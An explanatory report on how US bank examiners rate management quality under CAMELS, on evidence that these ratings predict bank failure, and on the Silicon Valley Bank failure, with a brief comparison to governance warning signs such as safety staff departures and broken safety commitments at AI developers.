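# Supervisory ratings of management quality and governance warning signs at AI developers

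## How bank examiners rate management

Bank supervisors in the United States give each bank a management rating, which grades how well it is run. This is one of six component grades in the CAMELS rating, which also includes an overall score. The other five, for capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, mainly concern a bank's finances. The management rating concerns its board, senior managers and controls, and some people who study banks regard a poor one as an early sign of trouble. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, sometimes show comparable signs, such as safety staff resigning, employees blowing the whistle, boards splitting, and companies breaking published promises.

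### Who examines banks, and how

Bank supervision is government oversight of banks. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* explains that regulation sets the rules a bank must follow, while supervision deals with the risks that no set of rules can anticipate. Supervisors judge whether a bank understands and controls its own risks and require it to correct what it does badly, but they do not run the bank.

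Three federal agencies share bank examination with the states, and a bank's charter determines which agency is responsible. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and federal savings associations. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that are members of the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises those that are not. A fourth agency covers credit unions. Together they supervise more than 8,500 institutions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). A joint council, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), writes the rating system they all use.

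Bank examiners work for a supervisor and have legal access to the staff and records of the banks they inspect. Under the FDIC's *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025), a chapter of the manual for its examiners, examiners must be able to see every record and speak to every employee. The FDIC examines a bank on site at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank is small and in good standing. At larger or riskier banks, the examination runs all year. Examiners test a sample of transactions and review the work of the bank's auditors. If the bank's controls hold up under testing, examiners can rely more on its internal reports and do less checking themselves.

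Near the end of the examination, the examiner in charge discusses the proposed ratings with senior managers and sometimes with the board. The ratings stay tentative until a regional director approves them. The bank then receives a written report, which it may not disclose except in very limited circumstances, so depositors and investors do not normally learn the ratings. Federal Reserve examiners also record specific weaknesses in writing as "matters requiring attention" or, if urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention". If the bank fails to fix them, that record helps examiners build a case for enforcement.

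### Six components and a composite

The rating system dates from 1979 and had five components until the FFIEC's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996) added a sixth, sensitivity to market risk. Examiners have used the 1996 text since then. On December 4, 2026, the FFIEC (2026) announced a final revision and recommended that the agencies adopt it. OCC examiners will keep applying the existing system until the OCC acts, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

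Examiners score each component from 1, the best, to 5, the worst, and give the bank as a whole a composite rating on the same scale. They set the composite by judging how much each component matters at that bank, not by averaging the scores. The 1996 definitions set loose limits. A bank with a composite of 1 generally has no component rated worse than 2, a bank with a composite of 2 none worse than 3, and a bank with a composite of 3 none worse than 4.

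Bankers complained in 1996 that giving examiners so much discretion made the ratings subjective. The FFIEC agreed, replying that "subjectivity and judgment cannot be eliminated" but that an examiner who knows the bank can apply them reasonably. It also kept statistics on comparable banks out of the rating definitions because it did not want examiners to rely on them to justify a score. Before adopting the new text, the agencies tested it in 185 examinations and found few significant differences from the old ratings.

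CAMELS applies to the bank itself. The Federal Reserve rates the large holding companies that own banks under a separate system, with three components and four grades. One component is "governance and controls", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Revisions to Large Financial Institution Rating System* (2025).

### What the management rating covers

In the 1996 text, the management rating reflects how well the board and senior managers can, "in their respective roles", identify, measure, monitor and control the bank's risks and run it safely, efficiently and within the law. Directors must make clear how much risk is acceptable and see that suitable policies exist, but they need not take part in daily business. Senior managers turn the directors' risk limits into working procedures.

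The FFIEC lists twelve factors, in no order of importance, and lets examiners consider others. Examiners assess how closely the board supervises the bank, whether staff follow internal policies, whether managers get accurate information in time, and whether the audits are adequate. They also check how the bank responds when auditors or supervisors recommend a change. They look at "management depth and succession", meaning whether the bank could cope if a senior person left, and at whether one dominant individual has too much authority. The remaining factors are pay policies and self-dealing, legal compliance, readiness for new risks, service to the community, and the bank's overall performance.

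Examiners adjust the standard to the bank. A small lender with a simple business and directors who know it well can earn a good score with fairly basic controls, while a complex bank needs detailed and formal ones.

| Score | Management rating | Composite rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong. Managers control all significant risks and deal with problems promptly. | Sound in every respect. |
| 2 | Satisfactory. Any weaknesses are minor, and managers are addressing them. | Fundamentally sound. Supervisors respond informally. |
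| 3 | Needs improvement. Managers may lack the ability the bank requires, and may control significant risks inadequately. | Some supervisory concern. Failure appears unlikely. |
| 4 | Deficient. Risk is excessive and the board must act at once. The bank may need new managers or directors. | Unsafe practices or conditions. Failure is a distinct possibility. |
| 5 | Critically deficient. Poorly controlled risks threaten the bank's survival. It must replace or strengthen its managers or board. | Failure is highly probable without outside help. |

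Because the definition of a 3 rating includes the word "may", an examiner can give that score when managers may be controlling a significant risk badly, even if the bank has not yet lost any money.

The 1996 text also requires examiners to give management "special consideration" when they set the composite, on the reasoning that a bank's risk depends heavily on how its managers respond when business conditions change or the bank starts something new. The FFIEC set no numerical weight, so examiners decide how much emphasis to add. When the agencies analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025, they found that management had influenced the composite more than any other component, particularly in recent years. They published that finding in the Federal Register in May 2026, in a proposal to delete "special consideration" and to tie most poor management ratings to material financial risk. According to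 the law firm Fredrikson, a Federal Reserve memo already instructs examiners not to weight management above the other components.

*Management* (2025), another chapter of the FDIC's manual, shows that examiners can only partly separate the quality of a bank's management from the bank's condition. A bank's loans, capital and earnings result largely from its managers' decisions, so findings on the other five components often largely determine the management rating. But the FDIC tells examiners not to rely on the bank's present condition alone. Managers who planned prudently and then faced a local depression deserve a better score than managers who caused their own losses. A good economy can also make a bank look healthy despite weak policies.

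### A sound bank with a poor management rating

Lakeside, an invented bank, has $2 billion in assets and offices in a region where property prices have risen for six years. It has doubled its lending to property developers. Nearly all of them pay on time, the bank's profits are at a record high, and its capital is far above the legal minimum.

The examiners find that the chief executive approves the largest loans alone. The board sees figures on property lending three months late. Twice the internal auditor has asked for a cap on such loans, and nobody has answered. There is no deputy who could take over. Each of these findings falls under one of the factors in the 1996 text, and none of them has cost Lakeside a dollar. The examiners give it these scores:

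| Capital | Asset quality | Management | Earnings | Liquidity | Market risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Lakeside's component ratings average exactly 2, but a composite of 2 generally allows no component worse than 3, so its composite would normally be a 3. If the examiners had been milder and given management a 3, they could have chosen a composite of 2 or 3, and "special consideration" would have been a reason to choose 3.

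The gap between Lakeside's finances and its management might give early warning because bad management takes time to affect the finances. First the bank lends without proper limits. While prices rise, even its weak borrowers can refinance or sell, so the loans look good. When prices fall, borrowers stop paying, and the losses reduce earnings and then capital. Someone who studies only the financial figures sees the problem once earnings or capital fall. An examiner who asks why the auditor got no answer can see it when the unsafe lending begins, perhaps years earlier, when a cap on lending would still cost the bank little. *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* (Rossi, 2026), an opinion piece in the trade paper American Banker, argues similarly that less scrutiny of management would blind regulators to clear signs of future problems.

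Lakeside might still turn out fine. The boom could last, or the chief executive could be an excellent judge of borrowers. Banks in this position tend to resist criticism, and the FDIC warns its examiners that managers of a bank that is healthy in almost every respect may see no need for written policies. If the examiners had let Lakeside's good results decide the management rating, they would have given it a 2, which would have added no information beyond the accounts. The rating can provide a separate warning only when examiners are willing to depart from the financial figures.

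### Leading indicators, soft signals and false alarms

A leading indicator is a sign that changes early enough for someone to act before the harm occurs. How early that must be depends on the remedy. If a bank needs six months to replace its chief executive, a sign that appears a week before depositors flee comes too late for that, though it may still give supervisors time to arrange an orderly closure.

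A soft signal is evidence about how an organization is run, rather than a measurement of its finances or products. The auditor's unanswered requests at Lakeside are a soft signal, while Lakeside's capital ratio is a hard number. Soft signals don't always appear before the trouble starts. A finance director may resign because trouble is coming, or because it has already arrived and the public doesn't know yet.

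A false alarm is a warning about an organization that does not later get into trouble. Because failures are rare, even a fairly accurate warning sign produces many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 banks will get into serious trouble within two years, and that examiners give poor management ratings to 8 of those 10 and to 50 of the other 990. They have caught most of the troubled banks, but only 8 of their 58 warnings, about one in seven, were right. If they required stronger evidence, they might warn about only 5 of the troubled banks and 10 of the sound ones. A third of their warnings would then be right, but they would miss half of the troubled banks. Which approach is better depends on how much harm a failure does and how much a mistaken warning burdens a sound bank.

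False alarms are also hard to count accurately. If Lakeside's board reads the examiners' report, caps its property lending and survives the next downturn, the warning will be counted as a false alarm, even though it may have saved the bank.

A warning signal is actionable when it is tied in advance to a defined response by a named body. The FDIC's examination schedule provides a modest example. A bank with less than $3 billion in assets can qualify for the 18-month interval between examinations only if it scored 1 or 2 on both its management and composite ratings. If it scores 3 for management, it automatically returns to yearly examinations, even if its composite is a 2.

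### Signs at AI developers

Four kinds of event at AI developers resemble what bank examiners look for. Safety staff leave, sometimes several in a short time, which bears on the depth of management and on how leaders treat internal criticism. Whistleblowers report what they believe to be wrongdoing or danger to the authorities or the public, often after complaints inside the company have failed. Boards split or fall out with the chief executive, which raises the question of who controls the company. Developers break or weaken published commitments, including their safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. All four are soft signals, and it takes evidence to establish whether any of them is also a leading indicator. As of early December 2026, no public authority is known to grade an AI developer's management as examiners grade a bank's.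 Outsiders mostly learn of these events from the press, court papers and the people who left, and they lack an examiner's access to the remaining staff and the company's records.

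## Do examiners' ratings warn of bank failure in time?

Economists can test whether ratings warn of bank failure because US supervisors have kept the scores for decades, and hundreds of the banks they scored have failed. Most of the research is on the composite rating, which predicts failure very accurately in a bank's final year but much less accurately before that. Fewer studies isolate the management rating. They suggest that a poor management rating predicts trouble among banks with similar finances, but the studies with the clearest controls measure trouble by later ratings rather than by failures.

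### Ratings of banks that later failed

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations between 2000 and 2023. The data cover around 10,000 banks, about 550 of which failed. They include the composite rating each bank held in each quarter, so a bank that failed appears many times, at different times before its failure.

| Composite rating | All banks | Failing banks, last five years | Failing banks, last year |
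|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 6% | 1% |
| 2 | 57% | 46% | 6% |
| 3 | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | 24% | 70% |

In the last year before failure, 70% of the banks' ratings were a 5 and 17% were a 4. Over the last five years, though, 46% were a 2 and 6% were a 1, so banks heading for failure had healthy ratings slightly more than half the time. The share of 2s must have been higher than 46% in the first four of those years, because the five-year figure includes the last year, when few banks still had a 2.

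Banks rated 1 or 2 almost never failed within the next three years. Silicon Valley Bank was an exception. According to Correia and colleagues, it was rated 2 before it failed in March 2023. Within three years, 6% of banks rated 4 and 30% of banks rated 5 had failed. Under the 1996 definitions, a 5 means that failure is highly probable without outside help, yet about 70% of these banks had not failed three years later. Some presumably got help, or changed course because supervisors made them.

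*Could a CAMELS Downgrade Model Improve Off-Site Surveillance?* (Gilbert, Meyer and Vaughan, 2002) found that 53 of the 58 bank failures it counted from 1993 to 1998 were of banks with a composite CAMELS rating of 3 or worse at least a year before they failed. The paper also cites an FDIC history, which found that 74% of banks that failed between 1980 and 1994 had such a rating two years before failure.

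### One year ahead and five years ahead

To measure how well ratings predict failure, Correia and colleagues built simple statistical models that estimate each bank's chance of failing. They scored the models by the AUC, or "area under the curve". Every bank whose estimated chance of failing is above a chosen cut-off is flagged as a future failure. Lowering the cut-off catches more failing banks but also wrongly flags more sound ones. The curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of sound banks wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off.

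The area under that curve (AUC) is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen bank that failed than to a randomly chosen bank that did not. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. The figures below come from tests in which the models used earlier data to predict failures in later years.

| When the bank failed | Composite rating | Financial figures | Both together |
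|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| In two to three years | 76% | 83% | 86% |
| In four to five years | 66% | 78% | 79% |

One year ahead, the composite rating predicted bank failure slightly better than a model based on a bank's income, funding and loan growth. Beyond a year, the model did better. At four to five years, even a model based almost entirely on loan growth scored 74%, compared with 66% for the composite.

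The rating predicts failure best in the last year before it happens, when the trouble is usually already visible in the accounts. In 71% of the observations from that year, the failing bank was already officially short of capital. A rating of 5 at that point leaves time to arrange a sale to another bank, which is how most failures end, but little time to replace the managers and repair the loans.

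Much of the ratings' weakness at longer range comes from fast-growing banks. Banks whose lending had grown fastest over the previous three years were the most likely to fail within five years, but examiners rated them only slightly worse. Between 2000 and 2007, lending grew at a historic pace, while the share of banks rated 3 or worse stayed historically low. Correia and colleagues suggest that examiners may neglect the risk of a downturn, as investors do. Examiners may also see a downturn coming but hesitate to act, because restricting a profitable, growing bank that turns out to be sound can do economic and political harm. Examiners have tended to rate banks like Lakeside, the invented bank that doubled its property lending, too favorably.

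The composite rating contains some information that the financial figures lack. Adding it to those figures raised the score from 83% to 86% at two to three years ahead, but by only about one point at four to five years.

### How fast a rating goes stale

A rating describes a bank at the time of its examination, and the bank can change a good deal before the next one. Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, measured how quickly ratings lose their value. (CAMEL became CAMELS in 1996.) They took the ratings on file at the end of 1987 for 9,880 banks, of which 244 failed between April 1988 and March 1990. They ranked the banks by rating, treated the worst tenth as predicted failures, and counted how many of the 244 failed banks were in it. They then did the same with a ranking based on seven figures from the banks' quarterly financial reports.

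| Ratings included | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by financial figures |
|---|---|---|
| From the latest quarter | 89% | 87% |
| From the last two quarters | 88% | 87% |
| From the last three quarters | 78% | 85% |
| From the last four quarters | 73% | 86% |
| All ratings on file | 74% | 88% |
| Only ratings from 1986 or earlier | 59% | 95% |

Recent ratings predicted bank failures about as well as a model based on banks' financial figures. When Cole and Gunther included ratings that were three quarters old, the ratings did worse than the model, and far worse for banks last rated in 1986 or earlier. The comparison is slightly unfair to examiners, though, because they make banks write off bad loans, which corrects the accounts that the model relies on.

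Congress has required regular examinations since 1991, so very old ratings are now rare. Supervisors also examine weak banks more often. In Correia and colleagues' data, failing banks had an examination every 177 days on average in their last year. When the researchers repeated their comparison using only examination dates, the results were similar, so outdated ratings are probably not the main reason the composite predicts failure poorly further ahead.

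Between visits, supervisors run statistical models on banks' quarterly financial reports. *Forecasting High-Risk Composite CAMELS Ratings* (Gaul, Jones and Uysal, 2019) found that the standard method does as well as four more complicated ones at forecasting a composite rating of 3 or worse, and that combining the methods improves the forecasts only modestly.

### Supervisors help decide which banks fail

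A US bank usually fails because a supervisor closes it. Depositors very rarely run before the closure, according to Correia and colleagues. Supervisors' role in closing banks makes the one-year predictions look more accurate than they are. An examiner who concludes that a bank cannot survive gives it a 5, and the authorities then close the bank, partly because of the same findings. The rating and the failure both follow from one judgment, so the rating will appear to predict the failure even if the judgment was wrong.

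Correia and colleagues show that whether and when a bank fails can depend on who supervises it. Many state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners, and the federal ones are stricter. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) had established this by comparing the ratings both gave the same banks. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, some banks happened to be due for a federal examination in the following months and others for a state one. Those due for a federal examination were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis, a large difference in a sample where only 3.4% failed. Supervisors also closed them about a year sooner.

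Stricter supervisors may have been closing the right banks. The failures they oversaw cost the deposit insurance fund less, partly because the banks had paid out less in dividends and had less time to gamble on a recovery. But whether a bank fails depends partly on its supervisor, so failures are not an independent check on a forecast.

There is also an error in the other direction, because a warning that prompts a bank to save itself, as Lakeside might have done, counts as a false alarm. These data can't show which error is larger. The first error is probably largest at one year, when the decision to close the bank is near, so the weaker results at two to five years may be a fairer test of what examiners foresee.

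### How many of the warnings would be false

Using the composite rating, Correia and colleagues could catch around 75% of the banks that failed within a year while wrongly flagging less than 1% of the others. With a looser cut-off, they caught close to 90% and wrongly flagged around 5%. Because failures are so rare, most of the warnings would be wrong with either cut-off.

Suppose there are 7,000 banks and 25 of them fail in a year, which is close to the average since 2000. The strict cut-off catches 75% of the 25, or about 19 banks. It also flags 1% of the other 6,975, or about 70. The loose cut-off catches 90% of the 25 and flags 5% of the rest.

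| | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Failing banks caught | 19 | 23 |
| Failing banks missed | 6 | 2 |
| False alarms | 70 | 349 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 21% | 6% |

A supervisor who loosened the cut-off would catch about four more failing banks and raise 279 more false alarms, roughly 70 for each extra bank caught. Gilbert and colleagues point out that a needless examination wastes examiners' time and disrupts a healthy bank. That burden is modest compared with that of an order to stop growing.

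These error rates are for the composite rating and cannot be used as estimates for the management rating, which examiners can lower long before a bank is near failure.

The share of correct warnings also depends on how many banks are failing, and failures come in waves. If its error rates stayed the same, the strict cut-off would catch two of the three failures in a quiet year and raise about 70 false alarms, so a supervisor who judged it by a few calm years would think it nearly useless. In a crisis year with 150 failures, it would catch about 113 and raise 69 false alarms, so more than 60% of its warnings would be right.

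Combining examiners' ratings with financial figures reduces false alarms. Correia and colleagues also looked at the shortest lists of suspect banks that would include a tenth of those that failed within a year. Of the banks listed, 28% failed when the list was based on the composite rating, 30% when it was based on financial figures, and 50% when it was based on both.

### What the management rating adds

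The composite rating combines six grades, so its record cannot show whether the management grade helped predict failure. Correia and colleagues charted the six grades at failing banks and found that all of them worsened, most often capital, asset quality and earnings. That does not suggest management was the main warning, but it also does not show which grade worsened first.

A proper test has to account for the overlap between the management rating and the other five. Rehm writes in *Managers No Longer an Afterthought in Camels Ratings*, an American Banker column, that a profitable bank with plenty of capital once automatically got a good management grade. The Bank Policy Institute, a bank lobby, objects in *Shifting Sands in Supervision* that the other components already assess management. In either case, a poor management rating could predict trouble only because it reflects problems already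 visible in the accounts. Researchers therefore need to compare banks with similar finances.

Gilbert and colleagues did this for banks with a composite of 1 or 2, asking which would drop to a 3 or worse within two years. Their model used ten financial ratios, the bank's size, whether its composite was a 1 or a 2, and a marker for banks whose management rating was worse than their composite, such as a 3 for management with a composite of 2. At these banks, examiners had doubts about the managers that had not yet shown up in the results.

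The marker's coefficient was between 0.405 and 0.515 in all six estimates of the model, which covered overlapping two-year periods from 1990 to 1996. Each coefficient was statistically significant at the 1% level, meaning that if the marker made no difference, one that far from zero would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The coefficient comes from a probit model, which combines a bank's risk factors into a single index and converts the index into a probability using a bell curve. It therefore can't be read as a percentage, and its effect on the probability depends on the bank's starting risk. A bank with a 5% chance of a downgrade without the marker would have an 11% to 13% chance with it, and would still be much more likely to keep its good rating than to lose it.

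This is the clearest evidence that the management rating contains an early warning of its own. But examiners also decide on downgrades, and an examiner who reads a predecessor's complaints about the managers may simply come to agree with them. The practical gain was also small. Gilbert and colleagues tested how well their model ranked banks in later years, on a scale where random selection scores 50 and lower is better. It averaged 19.6, against 23.2 for a failure model the Federal Reserve already used. They concluded that their model would add little in calm times, though it might do more at the start of a downturn. Since they tested the model as a whole, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the marker.

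Dahl and Coster (2022), in *Subjective Assessment of Managerial Performance and Decisionmaking in Banking*, dealt with the overlap differently, by using the component ratings to build a measure of examiners' opinion of managers that is statistically independent of the more quantitative information. In 27,484 cases from 2011 to 2017, a better opinion was followed by more upgrades and fewer downgrades in the bank's component ratings.

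They also found that companies that own several banks tended to give more resources to the banks whose managers had good ratings from examiners. Bankers made these decisions, so this is not just one examiner agreeing with another. But the bankers may have known the ratings and acted on them.

The results of Gilbert and colleagues and of Dahl and Coster clearly hold after controlling for finances, but both mainly concern later ratings. Other studies examine outcomes closer to actual harm but are less decisive about management. Gaul and Jones (2021), economists at the OCC, found that the composite and management ratings both significantly predicted banks' later performance and risk between 1984 and 2020, though this could partly reflect the ratings' overlap with finances.

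Wheelock and Wilson (2005), in *The Contribution of On-Site Examination Ratings to an Empirical Model*, studied bank failure using a model of how long banks survive. The composite and component ratings both helped explain which banks failed, and a downgrade raised the risk of failure more at a bank that was already weak. This is stronger evidence for component ratings in general than for the management rating in particular.

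*Grading bank managers* (2023), a paper from the Kenan Institute at the University of North Carolina, links better management ratings to fewer bad loans later and a lower likelihood of failure. The link between management ratings and performance was stronger when the economy was uncertain. Banks with a management rating worse than their composite rating tended to perform worse later, which fits Gilbert and colleagues' finding.

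None of these results shows how far ahead of the losses a poor management rating typically comes. Gilbert and colleagues' two-year window suggests that it can come early enough for supervisors to act, but a downgrade in the first month of that window counts the same as one in the last.

### When examiners disagree

A rating is also less useful as a warning if it depends on who gives it. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) studied banks that rotate among the examiners of a state or region. Because the rotation largely determines who examines which bank, an examiner who regularly gives worse scores than expected from the banks' finances is probably harsh, rather than repeatedly assigned bad banks.

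They estimate that a bank that would otherwise get a 2 has a 4.2% chance at each examination of getting a 3 or worse because of the examiner it draws, and a 5% chance of getting a 1 for the same reason. For comparison, 6.7% of banks with a 2 move to a 3 for any reason. On the figures above, a population of 7,000 banks would include about 4,000 with a 2. If the 4.2% applied to all of them, roughly 170 would get an unsatisfactory rating in each round of examinations because of the examiner they drew.

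When a bank's rating was one point worse because its examiner was harsh, its capital rose by 24% of the typical level within a year and its loan growth fell sharply. Banks in states where ratings were hard to predict also seemed to hold extra capital and lend less as a precaution.

The management rating is a large part of the problem. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it accounts for about half the weight in the composite, which is consistent with the agencies' finding that management has influenced the composite most. It is also the most subjective of the six grades, and the researchers suspect that examiners give too much weight to impressions from meetings. Examiners also disagree about how much the other components matter, so two examiners could give a bank the same six grades but different composites.

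Yet the examiners' discretion added useful information. Agarwal and colleagues found that the part of each rating not explained by the bank's finances predicted which banks' existing loans would soon get worse. They looked at loans made before the examination because the new rating was unlikely to have changed their quality. Examiners also predicted trouble better than a simple formula based on financial data alone. A revised version of the paper, *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), found that machine-learning models beat the ratings at narrow forecasting tasks, and that moderate limits on how examiners weight the subjective components make ratings more accurate. These findings are an argument for keeping the management rating but limiting its influence.

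Similar evidence comes from the Federal Reserve's separate ratings of the companies that own banks. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, examined 25,245 of those ratings from 2005 to 2023. Financial data, market data and earlier ratings explained 70–80% of the variation. Ratings differed more from what those data predicted when examiners visited in person, when they worked nearby and when the company was not publicly traded, which suggests that examiners were using information outsiders lacked. The effects were small, though. An on-site visit added less than a thirtieth of a grade to the typical gap between the actual and predicted ratings.

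Agencies differ in leniency, as individual examiners do. In an earlier version of the study comparing federal and state examiners, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) found more failures and problem banks in states with more lenient supervision. The study covered state banks with less than $10 billion in assets and ratings of 3 or better, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, so its findings may not apply to the largest banks.

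Examiners' standards also shift over time. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that examiners were most lenient, compared with what the data predicted, during the 2008 financial crisis. They were strictest in 2014, after Congress had tightened the law, and became more lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. The same score could therefore mean different things in different years.

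## Silicon Valley Bank: weaknesses found but not acted on

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them, failed on March 10, 2023. Examiners had criticized its risk management in writing for four years, while rating its management satisfactory for most of that time. After the failure, the Federal Reserve published examination letters that it normally keeps confidential, so outsiders can see what supervisors knew and when.

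Federal Reserve staff who had not supervised Silicon Valley Bank wrote a review in about six weeks. They note in the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) that they had the benefit of hindsight. The agency's Office of Inspector General (OIG), an internal watchdog, published its own inquiry in September 2023. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has also studied the case.

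### How the bank failed

The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) traces the failure to rapid growth, from about $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion by the end of 2021. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose market value when interest rates rise. It classed most of them as "held to maturity", so the losses did not reduce its reported capital unless it sold. By the end of 2022, the unrealized loss on those bonds was $15.2 billion, nearly as much as the bank's $15.5 billion in equity.

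About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, which gave customers a strong reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9 and asked to withdraw another $100 billion on the morning of March 10, when California's bank regulator closed the bank.

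### Four years of criticism

The dates and ratings below come from the Federal Reserve review.

| Date | What examiners recorded | Management rating in force | Time before failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Risk management still needs "significant efforts" | 2 | 4 years |
| April 2020 | Risk staff lack authority, tools and resources | 2 | 35 months |
| May 2021 | Managers react to some risks instead of anticipating them | 2 | 22 months |
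| November 2021 | Six findings on liquidity, two of them urgent | 2 | 16 months |
| May 2022 | Urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit | 2 | 9 months |
| August 2022 | Examiners lower the management and composite ratings | 3 | 7 months |

The downgrades of August 17, 2022, were the bank's first since at least 2017. Until that day its composite rating had been 2 and its liquidity rating 1. It failed with a composite rating of 3, which means failure appears unlikely. That was unusual because, according to Correia and colleagues, bank closures almost never surprise supervisors.

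According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review, examiners kept the management rating at 2 in May 2021 because the bank was earning well and its weak controls had not yet harmed it. The reviewers thought the rating definitions would have allowed a 3. Examiners had let good results determine the rating, as they could have done at Lakeside.

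They had come close to a downgrade three months earlier. In February 2021, after poor results in an examination of the bank's computer systems, examiners told its managers to expect an enforcement action. The Federal Reserve OIG found that they also considered lowering the management rating to 3, but then dropped both the enforcement action and the downgrade and chose to monitor the bank's progress. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its own review, which was written much faster, states that examiners did not discuss a management downgrade in this period. The OIG's account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and cites internal messages.

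The harshest criticism came in a letter dated May 31, 2022, and published after the bank failed. In it, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's regulator told the directors that their oversight was inadequate. The board's risk committee had never met privately with the chief risk officer. Directors relied on the chief executive's opinion of both the chief risk officer and the chief auditor, the two people whose job was to check on management. The auditors had left the risk department out of their audit plans for 2020 and 2021, despite signs that it was weak. Executives' pay did not depend on how well they managed risk.

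Each of the letter's three findings had a deadline of August 31, 2022, but by then the bank only had to produce a plan or an assessment of what was missing.

When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as its peers. The oldest dated from June 2019, and 12 were urgent. Twenty concerned governance and controls, including 13 about computer systems and data security. Only one was about the bank's modeling of interest-rate risk. The number of findings also depends on how closely examiners look. They spent 24,719 hours on the bank in 2022, up from 6,872 in 2020, and about half of the open findings dated from 2022 or later.

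### The vacant post of chief risk officer

The chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, stepped down on April 29, 2022, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). Her successor, Kim Olson, took over in December, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. The post was empty for seven to eight months, while interest rates rose quickly and deposits fell. A committee of senior risk officers filled in, but many were new, and in August examiners noted that they were "still completing baseline assessments".

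The departure of Izurieta, the chief risk officer, is a less clear warning sign than it first appears. According to the Federal Reserve review, examiners and the bank had both concluded that she lacked the experience a large bank needs, so her departure was partly an attempt to fix this weakness. A federal rule requires large bank holding companies to have a qualified chief risk officer. Supervisors could have cited the bank for breaking it, but decided not to because the bank was searching for a replacement.

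In July 2022, while the post was vacant, the bank removed the last of its hedges against rising rates. It had begun removing them in March, when Izurieta was still in the job, so the vacancy can't fully explain the decision. Investors had little chance to use the vacancy as a warning sign, because the bank didn't disclose the terms and date of her departure until a filing on March 3, 2023, a week before it failed.

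### Why the findings led to so little

The delay began with staffing. In 2018, after Congress loosened the law, the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its large-bank program, which involves closer supervision, from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion. That kept Silicon Valley Bank under lighter supervision for at least three more years. Scheduled supervisory hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, when supervisors cancelled five examinations of the bank. A planning tool designed for small banks recommended 50 hours a year for reviewing liquidity.

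In 2021 the bank outgrew that program and a new team took over. The Federal Reserve OIG found that supervisors had no written guidance for such a handover and did not want to appear to be applying large-bank standards early. They did not finish staffing the team until August 2022, when the bank had about $50 billion more in assets than at the handover.

The new examiners quickly saw the problems and considered lowering the management rating in the fall of 2021. Their predecessors had given management a 2 only months before, and the new examiners were reluctant to reverse that without more evidence. Federal Reserve Board staff let them postpone the ratings for six months so that they could examine the bank's governance first. That examination led to the May 2022 letter, and the downgrade followed in August, about nine months after the team first discussed it.

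Supervisors told the Federal Reserve reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. No formal policy required either. The two official inquiries differ on how much this pressure mattered. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the OIG did not blame a less assertive culture and was more critical of the supervisory staff.

The handover also moved the holding company to a new rating system. In August 2022 supervisors rated the company "Deficient-1" for governance and controls, the second-lowest of four grades. The lowest, "Deficient-2", was for weaknesses that already threatened a company's safety. Supervisors did not think these weaknesses did, because the company's financial results still looked satisfactory.

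Two responses were tied to the new ratings in advance. The Federal Reserve told the company in September that it no longer counted as well managed, which restricted certain activities, such as buying other financial firms, but did not affect the bonds it already owned. A Deficient-1 grade also creates a presumption that supervisors will take informal enforcement action, in this case a memorandum of understanding. Several offices in two agencies had to review the draft, and they paused to consider whether to add findings from upcoming examinations. The memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed, after more than seven months of work.

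US rules require supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels, but Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital was satisfactory. Regulators had considered adding triggers based on something other than capital but never did, according to GAO findings quoted in RegReport's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). GAO later added that the Federal Reserve had no enforceable rule on corporate governance and risk management, which "may have contributed to delays" in acting against the bank, as quoted in RegReport's *Weaknesses in process for escalating supervisory concerns need to be addressed* (2024).

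The Federal Reserve notes that reviews after the 2008 financial crisis had already described supervisors who found deficiencies but did not always insist that banks fix them quickly.

### Signature Bank

Signature Bank, in New York, failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. It too had grown fast by relying on uninsured deposits. Its federal supervisor was the FDIC, which reviewed its own conduct and published the results in April 2023.

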